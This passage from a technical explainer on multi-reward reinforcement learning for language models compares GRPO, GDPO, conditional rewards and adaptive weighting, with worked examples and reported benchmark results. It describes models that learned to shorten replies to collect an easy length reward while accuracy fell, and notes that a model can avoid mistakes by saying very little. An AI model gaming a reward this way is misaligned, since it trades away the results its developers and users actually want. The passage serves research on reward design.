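In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the models learned within about 100 steps to keep their replies short, and correctness fell meanwhile. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit on length.

Part of the reason is that GRPO cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong. GDPO doesn't cancel it within a group, but training still favours an easy reward. Writing less is one habit that works on every problem, so the updates from different prompts reinforce each other, whereas solving harder problems requires many different improvements.

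The weighted sum may also favour the easy reward more than the developer realises. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems with long reasoning and 25% with short reasoning. With a weight of 1 on correctness and $w$ on length, long replies earn 0.4 on average and short ones $0.25+w$. The model should write short replies at any $w$ above 0.15, even though it would then solve over a third fewer problems.

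One remedy is to pay the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=\begin{cases}r_{\text{easy}}&\text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer now earns no reward. Short replies earn $0.25(1+w)$ on average, so long replies earn more for any $w$ below 0.6. The developer has changed the objective from the share of short replies to the share of replies that are both short and correct.

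With this rule, GDPO raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. The share of replies over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On an easier benchmark, where the model answers 94% of questions correctly, that share rose only to 1.4%. This difference is expected under the new objective, because the rule gives the model no incentive to keep wrong answers short. GRPO gained less accuracy from the rule, reaching 53.3% on AIME with 29.2% of replies too long. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect with the rule.

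*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same approach after four unsuccessful attempts with GDPO variants. None beat a baseline that used a single reward, with the secondary rewards conditional on correctness. The attempts weren't clean tests of the algorithm, since one ran out of memory, but the paper attributes two of the other failures to extra rewards diluting the signal from correctness.

The condition can be something other than correctness, such as length. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe images and gives the reward for good writing only if the description's length falls within a set range relative to the length of a reference description. The range has a lower limit because a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little.

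A condition can also select a reply that no weighted sum can. In the earlier example, A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). If the reward counts helpfulness only when safety is at least 4, with a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and 1 on safety, then A scores 0, B scores 10 and C scores $4w+4$, so C is the best reply for any $w$ above 1.5. Mixing A and B then no longer beats C, because the condition applies to each reply and not to the average.

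### Changing the weights during training

SA-MRPO's weights change as the model improves. If correctness averages 0.40 and format 0.95, equal stated weights become 0.60 and 0.05 with $\gamma=1$, so correctness counts twelve times as much. In mathematics experiments by Wang and colleagues, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 points, and the easier rewards stayed near their previous levels. Each result comes from a single training run. The rule can also waste effort on a reward that the model can't improve, since a score stuck at 0.1 keeps nearly its full weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a score below the maximum can't always be improved.

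Lu, Wang and colleagues criticise fixed weights and propose two alternatives. The first strengthens the reward when the current policy adds a new trade-off to those already found, as measured by hypervolume. The second recomputes the weights from the objectives' gradients, so that objectives with more room for improvement can receive a larger share of the update. They report that, on mathematics problems, these schemes reached better trade-offs in fewer steps than their three fixed-weight settings.

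A fixed schedule is simpler. Chen and colleagues first reward their model for answering questions from an image, then gradually shift the weight to answering from a short list of facts the model has extracted from that image. The two rewards have equal weight halfway through the warm-up period, and only the second counts by the end. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust if the model learns more slowly than expected, but it is easy to reproduce and adds no noise to the weights.

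### What DeepSeek has disclosed

Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, combines rule-based outcome rewards with length penalties and language-consistency rewards, and that its version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, a reward's stated weight no longer cancels when it is the only reward that varies, and small differences stay small. But each reward's range then affects its influence, so a reward that runs from −3 to 3 can contribute six times as much as one that runs from 0 to 1. A developer who copies the list of rewards without their ranges could end up with a very different balance between them.
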